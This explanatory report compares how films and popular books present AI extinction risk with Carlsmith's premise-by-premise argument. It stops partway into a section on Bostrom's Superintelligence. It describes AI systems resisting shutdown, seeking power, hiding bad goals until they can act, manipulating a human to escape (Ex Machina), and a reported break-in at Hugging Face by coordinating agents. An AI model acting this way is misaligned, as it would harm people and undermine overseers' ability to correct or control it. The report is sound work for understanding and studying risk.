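# How popular books and films present AI extinction risk, and how they compare with the careful arguments

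## The argument for extinction risk from AI, and how a popular version can differ from it

AI safety is the field of research and policy work on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. People in the field work at nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Others work at government institutes in Britain and the United States, at universities and grantmaking foundations, and at the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The claim that AI could end humanity is much better known than the field's other claims. Most people encounter it in a film, a trade book or a documentary rather than in a technical paper.

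An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future, so the term also covers a world where people survive but machines make all the important decisions. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. People in the field also compare their p(doom), which is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

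This report compares popular works with the careful version of the argument, meaning its fullest published statement, with its premises, definitions and uncertainties. For extinction risk, a good candidate is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Other versions rely more on sudden jumps in machine ability. Carlsmith's has the advantage of splitting the case into premises and giving each a probability, so a reader who disagrees can see exactly where.

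### The argument, premise by premise

Somebody first has to build a very capable AI. Carlsmith sets the threshold at a system that outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. Such a system need not be superintelligent. The main reason to think it is possible is that the human brain works under tight limits. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern chip runs at about two billion cycles a second. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull.

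The system must also pursue goals. In Carlsmith's terms, it makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that is good enough to predict what gaining power over people would bring. This does not imply feelings or consciousness. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a language model on its own is only weakly goal-directed in this sense. But developers can embed one in a larger system that takes an objective in ordinary language, draws up a plan and executes it. They have a commercial reason to do so, since a system that acts without supervision can replace paid labour. A sceptic can still reject the argument at this step, because collections of narrow, specialised programs might do most of the work without any of them being a planner.

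The argument also requires the AI to have bad goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The usual example is the superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* whose only goal is to make paperclips. But the thesis is only about what is possible. As Carlsmith points out, intelligence and good goals might still be strongly correlated in practice, so the argument needs a separate reason to expect bad ones.

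That reason comes from how training works. Developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a system can score well on the stand-in without doing what they want. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique of the whole argument, recounts some standard examples. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in a new environment full of keys it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. The second agent's reward was correct, but the agent had learned a slightly different goal, which showed only in the new environment. Developers may also fail to notice a bad goal, because they cannot easily read a large network's internals and because a system with such a goal would have a reason to hide it.

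The argument holds that a wrong goal would be dangerous, and not just useless, because of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reasons for the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Whether a machine's goal is to calculate digits of pi or to cure a disease, it can't do so when it is off. The off-switch game in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* models the aim of staying in operation. Carlsmith compares the result with a nuclear accident. Contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but unlike a capable system with a conflicting goal, it isn't *trying* to spread. Such a system would have reason to harm people who threatened its plans or competed with it for resources, even if it didn't hate them.

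The argument also needs the premise that the system could win a conflict with humans. Carlsmith lists routes such as paying or blackmailing people, manipulating politics, inventing technology, coordinating with copies of itself and threatening destruction, and adds that a system could gain much of its power peacefully by selling useful services. A common argument for this premise is that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees, for example, are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

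The last premise is that nobody corrects the problem in time. It is easy to forget because it concerns people and institutions. Smaller failures would probably come first, such as an AI system stealing money or seizing some infrastructure. Companies would respond by recalling products, and governments by passing laws. Humanity has held back before, as with human cloning. But correction could still fail. Safer systems may cost more or do less, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage. Misaligned systems may behave well until they can gain by misbehaving. And if AI research becomes automated, there may be little time to learn from early failures.

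### Carlsmith's multiplication

Carlsmith divides the argument a little differently, with a separate premise about incentives and a final one that losing power would be a catastrophe. He gives each probability on the assumption that the premises above it are true, and all of them concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable, planning, strategically aware systems | 0.65 | 0.65 |
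| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

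The product 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

The product changes a great deal when only two factors change. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard and human resistance is weak might put the third and fifth premises at 0.80 instead of 0.40, which quadruples the result to about 21%. Setting both at 0.10 lowers it to 0.3%. Changing the first two premises has less effect. A reader who now regards capable, goal-directed systems as nearly certain, and sets both premises at 0.95, gets about 9%. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses ran from roughly 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He offers the numbers to help locate disagreement and asks readers to hold them very lightly.

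One long-running objection to this method is that splitting a claim into many steps biases the result downward, an error Yudkowsky calls the Multiple Stage Fallacy. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and someone who never goes above 0.9 for any premise can reach at most 53% with six premises and 28% with twelve, whatever the subject. The fifth probability also assumes that misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and someone who estimates it with today's world in mind will probably go too low. Finally, the conclusion can come true even if a premise is false, for example if a laboratory builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives.

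Carlsmith raises these problems himself and adds a percentage point or two for the skipped paths. He also recasts the argument with three premises, at 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20, which again gives about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was already used to the longer list and had tried to make the versions agree. But the objection doesn't make a short argument sound either, since some conclusions depend on many things being true, and a one-sentence version can leave them unstated.

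### A small theorem about keeping options open

Instrumental convergence began as an informal idea. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved part of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and a toy case shows how the proof works.

Suppose a machine can go left to a single end state, A, or right to a junction where it can choose between B and C. It stays in whichever end state it reaches, and its reward depends only on that state. We don't know its goal, so we draw the rewards for A, B and C at random, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal two times in three. With 99 end states on the right, it would be optimal 99 times in 100. If A represents being switched off, then the best plan for most goals drawn this way is to avoid being switched off, even though the draw gives survival no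 special value.

Turner and colleagues' argument does not require the rewards to be independent. If an assignment of rewards makes A the best end state, swapping the rewards of A and B makes B the best, so the machine should go right. Each assignment that favours left can be paired in this way with one that favours right, so among all the rearrangements of a given assignment, at least as many favour right as left. The general result covers finite Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states and collects reward as it goes. It applies when one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another.

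In this work, power means how well an agent in a given state could do, on average, over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward, and the junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards. (It is a coincidence that this equals the two-in-three probability.) The definition does not involve harm to anyone else.

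The proof describes optimal behaviour, so it does not show that any trained system will seek power. Turner and colleagues say that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would disempower others. Developers also do not choose rewards at random. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the need for optimality and covers a wide range of procedures that someone can redirect toward different outcomes by changing their settings. Even so, applying the result to real systems depends on how they learn. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicts power-seeking "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on", and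 experiments are needed to find out how far they do.

### What the critics dispute

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) starts from a gap in the informal argument. Something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with almost any project, but he does not try to become a billionaire because that would require more than he is willing to give. Likewise, a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by first amassing resources.

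Gallow then supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires come at random from the space of all possible desires, and asks which choices the agent is more likely than chance to make. He finds three tendencies: toward choices that leave less to luck, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that open up more choices later. He finds no general tendency toward survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. The fork in the toy case fits the third tendency, but Gallow denies that this tendency amounts to a drive for power in any ordinary sense. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the second tendency, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its desires.

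Tarsney defends a limited version of the argument. In his model, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the path that strictly expands what it can bring about. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no fact about which path gives more power. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants protection against the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the means to reach the few good ones. The result becomes informative again when near-absolute power is within reach, because such power would serve almost any goal. So on Tarsney's account, the worry is much stronger for a single system far ahead of everyone else than for one among many rivals.

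Thorstad asks how much power AI systems would want. Most people want money, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. The extinction argument needs systems that want power so badly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He also tries to break the theorem by replacing the off state with a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep for ever. By the same counting of options, most reward functions would then favour entering the network and never leaving. Either this trick would work on a real system, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or a clever system would see through it, in which case counting options is a poor guide to its behaviour.

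These objections seriously weaken the claim that a goal picked at random leads to catastrophe. They do less to weaken the claim that actual training, with its stand-in rewards, produces particular bad goals, so the argument comes to depend more on the premise about alignment. Thorstad's case against that premise is weaker. He argues that language models, unlike the simple agents in the tomato and key examples, understand what people mean. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can identify the right answer, but a chatbot's reply to a hypothetical is weak evidence of what an agent will do over weeks of unsupervised work, and the argument has always been more about what a system pursues than what it understands.

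A separate dispute concerns speed. An intelligence explosion, also called fast takeoff, is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that ability rises very fast. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in the 1960s, and in one of Bostrom's models intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons for doubt:

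- A claim this extreme needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures.
- One slow component can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps become instantaneous, the process runs only ten times faster.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits.
- In areas from chess to weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

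Thorstad's best historical example supports both sides. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving at the same pace because firms added more researchers and capital. AI that can do research is another way of adding researchers. Thorstad can fairly reply that such AI does not build chip factories or power stations overnight. His evidence also stops in early 2024, before two and a half years of rapid progress, so it cannot settle how fast AI is advancing now.

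Carlsmith's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. A slower rise in AI capabilities would give people more chances to notice and repair failures, which lowers the fifth probability in his list, but not to zero. Other versions of the argument depend more on speed, and Jakub Kraus raises this as an objection to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025).

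### How far specialists disagree

In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, organisers asked leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and neighbouring fields for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover other causes, such as nuclear war. It also combined two outcomes that people can judge very differently. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but still saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

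An older and much larger survey, from autumn 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is far above the median, which suggests that a minority gave very high estimates.

The two results come from different people answering different questions more than two years apart, so they do not measure a change of opinion. People who think the danger is small seldom make a career of preventing it, so a summit on existential risk will almost inevitably gather high estimates. Carlsmith acknowledges the same bias among his own friends and colleagues. Machine-learning researchers have their own biases, and their skill at building systems does not make them good at forecasting what societies will do with them. The spread of estimates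 is more informative than either average, and a work that reports a single expert view has chosen among very different ones. In an earlier forecasting tournament, estimates of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 ran from under one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Yudkowsky, according to Kraus, told a *New York Times* columnist that his chance of being killed by AI was 99.5%.

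### Four kinds of loss

A popular version can part from the careful one in four ways.

- An omitted premise is a step the conclusion needs that the popular version does not state or defend. Example: a story moves straight from "the machine is cleverer than we are" to "the machine defeats us".
- A substituted mechanism is a different cause of harm put in place of the one the argument gives. Example: the machine hates its makers, where Carlsmith needs only that people stand in its way.
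- Lost uncertainty is a probability or a conditional claim that becomes a flat assertion. Example: "about 5%, and highly unstable" turns into "AI will kill us all".
- A dated picture is a description of AI that was fair when written but no longer matches how systems are built. Example: a programmer types in one goal and the machine obeys it to the letter, although current language models learn from vast amounts of text and usually grasp what a request leaves unsaid.

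A popular version loses uncertainty only if it sounds more confident than the argument it presents. Gallow observes that Bostrom hedges most of his claims, while Yudkowsky calls the death of everyone the obvious result of building superhuman AI under present conditions. Stating Bostrom's position with Yudkowsky's confidence would therefore lose uncertainty, but reporting Yudkowsky's own view accurately would not. It is still fair to ask whether Yudkowsky's argument supports that much confidence.

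A popular version can simplify the argument without distorting it. A film can leave out Markov decision processes and still convey the right mechanism if it shows a machine blocking its own off switch because it cannot finish its task once it is off. An omission distorts the argument when the missing part would have changed the audience's mind. The same test applies to sceptical works. A book fails it by dismissing the danger because machines have no lust for power without mentioning that power is useful for other ends, since that is the premise it most needs to answer.

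## Hollywood's hostile machines: The Terminator, WarGames and Mission: Impossible

Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) features a machine that resists being switched off because it has a job to finish. The computer HAL 9000 runs most of a spaceship bound for Jupiter. After HAL makes a mistake, two astronauts decide to disconnect it. HAL kills one of them, along with three crew members in hibernation. When the survivor asks to come back aboard, HAL refuses, saying the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it.

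The BBC's *AI threats* points out that HAL arguably does what its makers asked, just not in the way they expected. The planners told HAL the voyage's real purpose, which was to follow up an alien signal, and ordered it to keep this from the two waking astronauts. In the sequel, *2010* (1984), HAL's designer blames the killings on that order because it conflicted with HAL's basic job of reporting information without distorting or hiding it. Killing the crew resolves the conflict, since HAL can then continue the mission without deceiving anyone.

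HAL is misaligned but not malicious. The BBC gives a present-day version, in which someone asks an AI system to make sure its answer matches a document and the system edits the document instead. Kubrick makes the point slightly less clear by having HAL say it is afraid as the survivor pulls out its memory, so a viewer can also attribute the killings to an ordinary wish to live.

### Waking up and going to war

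James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) explains much less. A soldier from the future says that Skynet, a defence computer, "got smart" and decided on extermination in a microsecond. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back.

The end of that sequence fits instrumental convergence. The careful argument doesn't need the beginning, because none of Carlsmith's premises requires consciousness. A viewer who learns from *Terminator 2* that the danger starts when the machine becomes self-aware will wait for a sign that may never come, and will be reassured by anyone who explains that computers aren't conscious.

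Skynet has a reason to fear people, because they tried to kill it. In *The Matrix* (1999), a program called Agent Smith is instead disgusted by them, and tells a prisoner that human beings are a disease and the machines are the cure. The film substitutes this disgust for the mechanism in the careful arguments. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) quotes Nick Bostrom's 2003 warning that treating superintelligence as if it were human is a rich source of misconceptions. Smith is a good example, since he sneers, loses his temper and hates the smell of people.

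The machines in *The Matrix* do want a resource. They keep people in tanks, dreaming, and harvest their heat and electricity. On NPR's *Cineplexity*, the science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel complained that this makes no thermodynamic sense. He is right, since a body can't give off more energy than it gets from its food, and the machines would do better to burn the food. The mistake also changes the argument, because machines that run on people have to keep huge numbers of them alive. A system that can get its electricity from power stations doesn't have to, so people matter to it only as far as they help or get in the way.

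Both films also depend on a war that people can fight. By 2029 human guerrillas have beaten Skynet, a new order of intelligence, so it sends a robot back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born. *The Terminator* therefore in effect rejects the premise that the system could win a conflict with humans, and on that point it is more hopeful than Carlsmith. A system with the quieter routes to power that he lists would have little need for armed robots, and good reason not to attack until it was sure of winning.

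The people in Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) have lost most of their power without an uprising. Robots do everything for them, and they can barely stand and don't mind. The BBC notes that the Center for AI Safety used the film to illustrate what the center calls enfeeblement. By definition, an existential risk need not kill anyone, and *WALL-E* shows this better than the war films do.

### Ava and her tester

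In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, who owns a search-engine company, brings a young programmer called Caleb to his remote house to judge whether a robot, Ava, has a mind. Ava persuades Caleb that she likes him and that he should rescue her, and he arranges her escape. Nathan then explains that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to get out. She escapes and leaves Caleb trapped in the house to die.

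Ava, in Ex Machina, makes it easier to picture Carlsmith's worry about misaligned systems that behave well for a time. Everything Caleb observes fits both a friendly machine and an unfriendly one, because a machine that wanted to leave would act the same way. Brumfiel, who finds this the most frightening of the AI films, says the ending brings home that you never knew what she was thinking. The plot would run the same way if she felt nothing at all, which is odd for a film supposedly about machine consciousness. She shows no hatred of Caleb, who has simply stopped being useful to her.

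The story ends with the robot's escape, though. Nathan predicts that AIs will one day look back on people as people look at fossils, but the film doesn't show how one escaped robot could lead to that outcome. It leaves out the premises that AIs would gain power and that nobody would correct the problem in time. Garland doesn't need these premises for a thriller about three characters in a house, but a viewer would need them to treat the film as a case for extinction risk.

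### What most film robots are like

These films are unusual. In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) identified 108 different robots in 134 films, counting bodiless AIs such as HAL. Of the 59 that work as servants or assistants, 49 stay loyal to their owners. R2-D2 in *Star Wars* and the inflatable nurse in *Big Hero 6* are more typical than Skynet.

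The count depends on which films Saffari and colleagues chose and how they grouped the robots. They chose mostly for current popularity and required only a score above 5 out of 10 on the website IMDb. About a third of the films dated from the previous five years and fewer than 6% from before 1980. Nearly all were in English, and hardly any were Japanese animation. The list also includes television, such as episodes of *Black Mirror*, and six of the 108 robots come from the *Terminator* series alone. The 59 servants and assistants exclude soldiers, the group in which Saffari and colleagues put the killer from *Terminator 2*. Another group, about 15% of the total, contains robots that begin in service and then leave it. If those robots are not among the 59, the loyalty figure is high partly by definition. The count also doesn't measure which characters audiences remember.

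The figures on appearance are less open to dispute. Of the 108 robots, 74 are humanoid. Of those 74, 63 contain visible metal and 68 interact with people at an almost human level. The typical film robot is therefore humanoid and visibly metal, whether it sides with humans or against them.

Saffari and colleagues also describe a common pattern in robot films. Once a robot is clever enough, it regards itself as a living being, so it wants to survive and develops emotions such as fear. In instrumental convergence, by contrast, the machine starts with a task and keeps itself running for the sake of that task. The mechanism substituted in *The Terminator* is therefore common in the genre and not just Cameron's choice.

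### Why the enemy has a face

Much of this follows from what a film needs, including a character for an actor to play. In a doctoral thesis on recent British and American film and television, Kidd (2023) calls the resulting figure the "sentient synthetic anthropomorph" and traces its form to storytelling, genre and the casting of stars. Hatred is also easier to perform and film than indifference, and the audience understands it at once.

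A film also needs a contest that could go either way for two hours. In the careful argument, the most worrying machine would be helpful and patient for years, and the first open sign of trouble might come too late for anyone to act. That leaves no room for a contest. A screenwriter can give the hero something to do by having the machine reveal itself early, or by giving it a central core that somebody can blow up, but this removes the reason for worrying in advance.

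The Entity, the villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), is a rogue AI with no body. It hides in computer networks and manipulates what people see. The writers gave it a human agent, Gabriel, who can fight Tom Cruise's character on top of a train, and added a two-part metal key that the characters steal from one another. Even so, the political scientist Drezner, in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, admires the stunts but does not count the Entity among the film's strengths.

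### Ronald Reagan watches WarGames

*WarGames* (1983) is closer to the careful argument than *The Terminator* (1984). After a drill in which too many officers refuse to launch their missiles, the American military gives a computer control of the launch system. David Lightman, a teenage hacker looking for new games, dials into it by accident and starts one called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer plays to win and prepares a real attack. It is dangerous because it has a goal and people have given it too much authority, not because it hates humanity or becomes self-aware. It stops after playing through every version of the war and finding that nobody wins, but the careful argument gives no assurance that a real system would stop.

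*WarGames* is reputed to have changed American policy. The main source for this is *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* combines extracts from the book with interviews with people involved. Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to dinner at his parents' house, and he arranged a screening at Camp David. Ronald Reagan saw the film there on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, was there and remembers Nancy Reagan asking whether it could really happen.

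Four days later, Reagan retold the plot to a meeting of cabinet members and congressmen and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the same question. Within about a week, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on protecting the government's communications and computers. Kaplan traces the directive directly to Reagan's question, which led to fifteen months of memos and working groups.

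The paperwork suggests a more complicated origin. A CIA routing sheet dated 7 September 1983 came with an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to the sheet, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a November 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Neither the sheet nor the draft mentions the film. But the CIA official who wrote the sheet noted that the draft now covered computers, a considerable change in scope, and that the NSA's new role was controversial.

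So officials were revising an existing policy, and the new part was computers, the subject of the film. The dates fit Kaplan's account, but they also fit a revision that would have happened anyway. Others wanted a revision too. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned the Defense Department about intruders for years. GAO's *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983), testimony given that October by Congress's auditors, called for a comprehensive policy. A House subcommittee published its own report the following April, according to later GAO testimony. Both came after many in Washington had seen or heard about the film, so they don't show what would have happened without it, but Ware's warnings show that the idea was older.

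The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), which Reagan signed, attributes the change to the merging of telecommunications and computing. It is mostly about foreign intelligence services, but also covers terrorists and criminals. It set up a steering group of senior officials and a working committee, and made the director of the NSA the national manager for the security of these systems. Kaplan reports that Donald Latham, the defence official in charge of the drafting, had worked at the NSA and knew what it could do. Neither the policy's contents nor Latham's knowledge of the NSA came from the film.

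The film probably put the question in the president's mind and forced his officials to answer it quickly. It may also have helped to get computers into the rewrite, though no document shows this. The film was partly passing on what an expert had already said. Ware had advised the screenwriters and told them that officers left lines into secure systems open so that they could work from home at weekends. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, observes in MEL Magazine that the Defense Department ignored Ware for years, then acted on his warning after it came through Hollywood and the president.

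Bankston also describes an effect on Congress, whose members watched clips from *WarGames* at committee hearings on the anti-hacking bills of 1984. Someone there called the film a realistic picture of the threat. The bills' provisions led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, still the main federal law on hacking. This is good evidence that the film shaped how legislators imagined a hacker, but weaker evidence that they would not have legislated without it.

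The legislation and the directive responded to the film's warning about people breaking into computers over telephone lines. Neither deals with a computer that can launch missiles, and Washington mostly left that danger alone. James Hartinger, the general in charge at the real air defence headquarters, had liked the part of the story about the computer when Lasker and his co-writer visited. He told them that the Pentagon kept pressing him to take humans out of the loop to speed things up. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was a model for the hero, believes that both superpowers put more people back in the loop after Reagan saw the film, but he offers no evidence. Weinberg accepts that the film stayed on Reagan's mind and strengthened his wish to get rid of nuclear weapons, but denies that any film changed his policy on them, because Reagan had formed his views long before.

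The historian of science David Kirby uses the term "WarGames Effect" for the wider practice of scientists advising on frightening films in the hope of winning support for a cause. He cites the 1998 asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, whose advisers wanted people to stop laughing at the idea of an impact. For this to work, the film has to show a disaster that people could still prevent. It also helps if the experts have struggled to be heard, as Ware had.

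### Joe Biden watches Mission: Impossible

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among many other measures, required companies building the most powerful AI models to share safety-test results with the government. The story that *Dead Reckoning* prompted the order comes from one passage in the Associated Press article *Biden wants to move fast on AI safeguards* (2023). Biden had watched the film at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed told the reporters that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

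Drezner quotes the surrounding paragraphs, which suggest that the film was a minor influence. Biden had held months of meetings. His science advisers discussed AI at two of their meetings and his cabinet discussed it at two more, and he questioned technology executives and civil society groups. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of recording. Drezner suspects from Reed's remarks that the fakes had more effect on Biden and that the film had more effect on Reed. The White House had also published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, nine months before the film opened.

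Other outlets mentioned the film but left out the meetings. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. According to the AV Club's headline, he apparently started taking AI seriously after the film, which is close to the opposite of what Reed said. Drezner found six such headlines, and none of the stories added any information about the order to the original report. Like a careless retelling of Carlsmith, the articles left out the uncertainty, changing "gave him more to worry about" to "persuaded him".

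The *Mission: Impossible* film therefore deserves very little credit for the 2023 order. With *WarGames*, Kaplan can point to a question that a general had to answer and a gap in policy that officials then filled. Nobody has identified a meeting or a clause in the order that resulted from the Entity. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Films as a way of reading the news

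Films may have more influence on how people understand events than on what governments do about them. In an NPR discussion broadcast in September 2026, after a week of warnings from insiders at AI companies, journalists repeatedly compared the news to films. Scott Detrow, a presenter, had been following the increasing use of AI to steer drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the drones reminded him of *The Terminator*. He described the film's lesson as being that if you give AI too much power, it will seize control and come to kill you.

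*The Terminator* is a poor comparison because its machines revolt, whereas soldiers choose to launch those drones. The worry is how much of the decision to kill they hand over to software, and what happens when the software gets it wrong. *WarGames* covers that problem.

Detrow did better with *The Matrix*. He had interviewed a whistleblower, Jacob Coxon, who told him that a rogue AI could "utterly dominate us". From the film, Detrow took Agent Smith's complaint that people have always seized power, pushed other species aside and changed the environment to suit themselves. The careful argument expects a powerful system with the wrong goal to treat people in roughly the same way, but without Smith's disgust.

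Brumfiel brought up a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said some 1,200 AI agents had coordinated the attempt and sent one another strange messages. Nobody had told them to break in; they did it to complete their task. He compared them to Ava because in both cases people did not know what the machines would do. HAL is a closer match in motive, since the agents were trying to finish a job, while Ava wants to escape.

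He doubted that the world was heading for the *Terminator* scenario just yet, and said he did not know what to make of the warnings. To explain why companies build something that worries their own staff, he used the example of nuclear weapons rather than a film. He said the people who made the bomb knew it was a bad idea, but each side feared that someone else would make it first. That fear fits under Carlsmith's premise that nobody corrects the problem in time.

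## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had studied risks to humanity's survival for years at Oxford University before he published *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risk from AI. It has 260 pages of argument, some of it in differential equations, and more than 40 pages of endnotes. In the preface, Bostrom says that he wrote it for a younger version of himself, and that he tried to make it easy to read but doesn't think he quite succeeded.

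*Superintelligence* sold well, reaching 17th place on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books for August 2014. That month Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In March 2015 Bill Gates said he would highly recommend it. Musk also gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, including $1.5 million for a centre led by Bostrom.

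Far more people have probably met the argument second-hand. Bostrom gave a TED talk in 2015, and the blogger Tim Urban turned much of the book into a long illustrated essay for *Wait But Why*. The researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group whose posts, such as *Superintelligence 12*, covered a few pages at a time. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the debate took place on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals, so both sides were caricatured, with headlines about either doom or a reprieve from it. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained about news articles illustrated with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face, and about critics who attacked film plots instead of the published arguments.

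### From human level to a single winner

Bostrom describes five routes to superintelligence. Two are building AI and scanning a human brain to run a copy of it on a computer. The other three are improving brains biologically (for instance, by selecting embryos), connecting brains to computers, and making networks and organisations work better. He expects slow progress on these three, so most of the book is about machines.

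Bostrom doesn't claim that a breakthrough is near. He reports expert surveys whose combined median gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, and he thinks these figures assign too little probability to later dates. He also estimates that repeating the evolution of human intelligence would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer at the time performed about 3 × 10¹⁶. Since nobody knows how much of evolution's waste an engineer could avoid, he concludes that the estimate is little help in judging how hard AI is.

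He then asks how quickly a machine would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. His answer depends on two quantities, the effort that goes into improving the system and the system's resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ recalcitrance

At first people supply most of the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the machine supplies most of it, so each improvement speeds up the next. In one of his models, intelligence rises a thousandfold in just under 18 months after the crossover. People supply a constant effort *c*, the machine supplies an effort equal to its intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Before the crossover only *c* counts, so intelligence grows at the rate *cI* and doubles every 18 months. After the crossover, which occurs when *I* = *c*, it grows at the rate (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next three doublings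 take 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months, and the formula gives an infinite value 18 months after the crossover.

The infinity comes from the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling. If it stayed constant, the same feedback would produce exponential growth, which might be fast or slow. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration. He thinks a takeoff lasting from minutes to a few years is more likely than one lasting decades, but writes that a slow one "cannot be excluded".

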